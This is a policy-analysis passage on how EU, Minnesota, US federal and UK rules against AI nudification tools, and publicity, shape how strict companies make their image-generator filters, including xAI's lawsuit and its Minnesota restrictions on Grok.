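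Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible on the afternoon of December 2. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to be down. Together, the ten sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU.

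One day is too short to judge a ban, but some countries weren't ready to enforce it. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework. The Brussels Times reported that Belgium still needed to pass a law appointing its authorities and hadn't set a date for the vote. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it could have enforced its existing rules more vigorously. The ban does fill a gap, since it applies to nudification sites of any size, while only very large platforms must carry out the risk assessments that Vergnolle studied.

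### American and British rules

Under a Minnesota law passed in May 2026 by 197 votes to 1, a company could be fined each time its filter misses a prohibited request. The law took effect on August 1. It bans the use and advertising of nudification technology, allows victims to sue, and provides for penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, with exceptions for cases that require technical or artistic skill, according to MPR News (2026).

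Under Elkan's rule, a penalty that large favors very strict filters. Suppose a wrong block costs the provider 10 cents in lost business and every miss costs it $500,000. The provider should then block any request with more than a 1 in 5 million chance of breaking the law. Even if only one miss in 1,000 led to the full penalty, the cut-off would be about 1 in 5,000. No classifier is that reliable, so the cheapest course might be to refuse all edits that show a real person's skin.

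xAI sued on July 27. Its lawyers argued that the law restricts protected speech and makes providers responsible for what users create even if safeguards are in place. They also objected that the definition of "intimate part" includes body parts that people routinely show in public, as Fortune (2026) reports. In its complaint, xAI mentioned kindergarten teachers who use Grok to make dinosaur coloring pages. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) replied that the ban doesn't apply to images of T. rexes or triceratopses. The joke is fair, but the harder cases are swimsuit pictures and medical illustrations, which a nervous company might block along with the nudes.

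A federal judge refused to suspend the law on September 4, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his finding that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. On October 2, an appeals court temporarily blocked the law, as MPR News (2026) reports in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law*.

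While it was in force, the law produced some of the best evidence that liability changes filters. Ticong reports that xAI disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions to Grok Imagine there. xAI said its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state rose by more than 10%. The company, the product and the harm were the same in neighboring Wisconsin, and the obvious difference was the law. xAI's rules already prohibited nudifying real people, so the law seems to have led the company to enforce them more strictly.

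The 10% figure comes from xAI, which wanted to show that the law was a burden. It also doesn't show how many of the extra blocks stopped fake nudes and how many stopped harmless uses that xAI said the law would prevent, such as restoring family photographs. If xAI removed the Minnesota restrictions after the appeals court's order, that would be further evidence that the law had caused them.

The main federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the law covers publication, it adds the most legal risk when a filter fails on a service like Grok's public account, which posted its pictures on X. It adds less for a generator that shows the picture only to the user.

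The Next Web reports that the British government planned to ban the tools themselves by the end of 2026. Digital Watch describes a wider package under which a platform that learns of an intimate image would have to stop people from uploading it again, and internet providers would get guidance on blocking sites that refuse to comply. Blocking repeat uploads limits the harm when a filter misses an image, but only after somebody has found the first copy.

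None of these laws penalizes over-refusal. The EU regulation describes its limits on free expression as "closely tailored", and Minnesota's law has its exceptions, but these provisions only reduce what a company has to block and don't require it to generate anything. xAI's First Amendment argument doesn't give users a right to a picture either, because the amendment restrains governments, not private companies. If Grok refuses to put the drama teacher's lead actor in a medieval cloak, she can complain or use another tool, but she can't ask a regulator to fine xAI. These laws therefore only push companies to make filters stricter, and any pressure to loosen filters has to come from users, competitors or the company's own views.

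### Do companies respond to harm or to headlines?

One hypothesis is that companies respond faster to publicity and liability than to severe harm. The seven changes that clearly made a product stricter allow a rough test. The companies first responded after about 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 7 and 9 days, a median of 3. The most severe harm was Grok's sexualized pictures of real women and children, and xAI was the slowest to respond. It took about 9 days from the start of the flood of images to introduce a paywall and 14 to announce a filter. Google took about two days to stop Gemini from drawing historically inaccurate senators.

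This fits the hypothesis, but it isn't strong evidence. If response times had nothing to do with severity, the most severe of the seven cases would still have the slowest response one time in seven. The result also depends entirely on xAI, whose rules are unusually permissive, so the delay may show more about xAI than about image generators in general.

Technical difficulty could explain some differences in speed, but it doesn't excuse xAI's delay with Grok. The company could have switched off edits of real people while it worked on a better filter, much as Google did with Gemini.

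Legal liability doesn't predict very well how quickly a company changes its filter. The three fastest changes involved Google Earth, Gemini and Microsoft's Image Creator, and none of those incidents carried an obvious risk of a large judgment. The law more clearly influences where a company applies a restriction. X geoblocked revealing pictures of real people only where they were illegal, and xAI imposed special limits in Minnesota. The harm is the same in each place, so its severity can't explain why the restrictions vary by location.

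Single cases give better evidence of publicity's effect than comparisons across the table, because every stricter change in the table followed some public attention, which leaves no ignored incidents for comparison. At Microsoft, the fault and the company stayed the same while the publicity changed, and the blocks came within two days. The sample shows that severe harm doesn't guarantee a fast response and that a company can act within days when it wants to, but it is too small to estimate how much faster publicity makes a typical company act. That estimate would require dated records of internal warnings and filter changes from several companies, including incidents that never reached the news.
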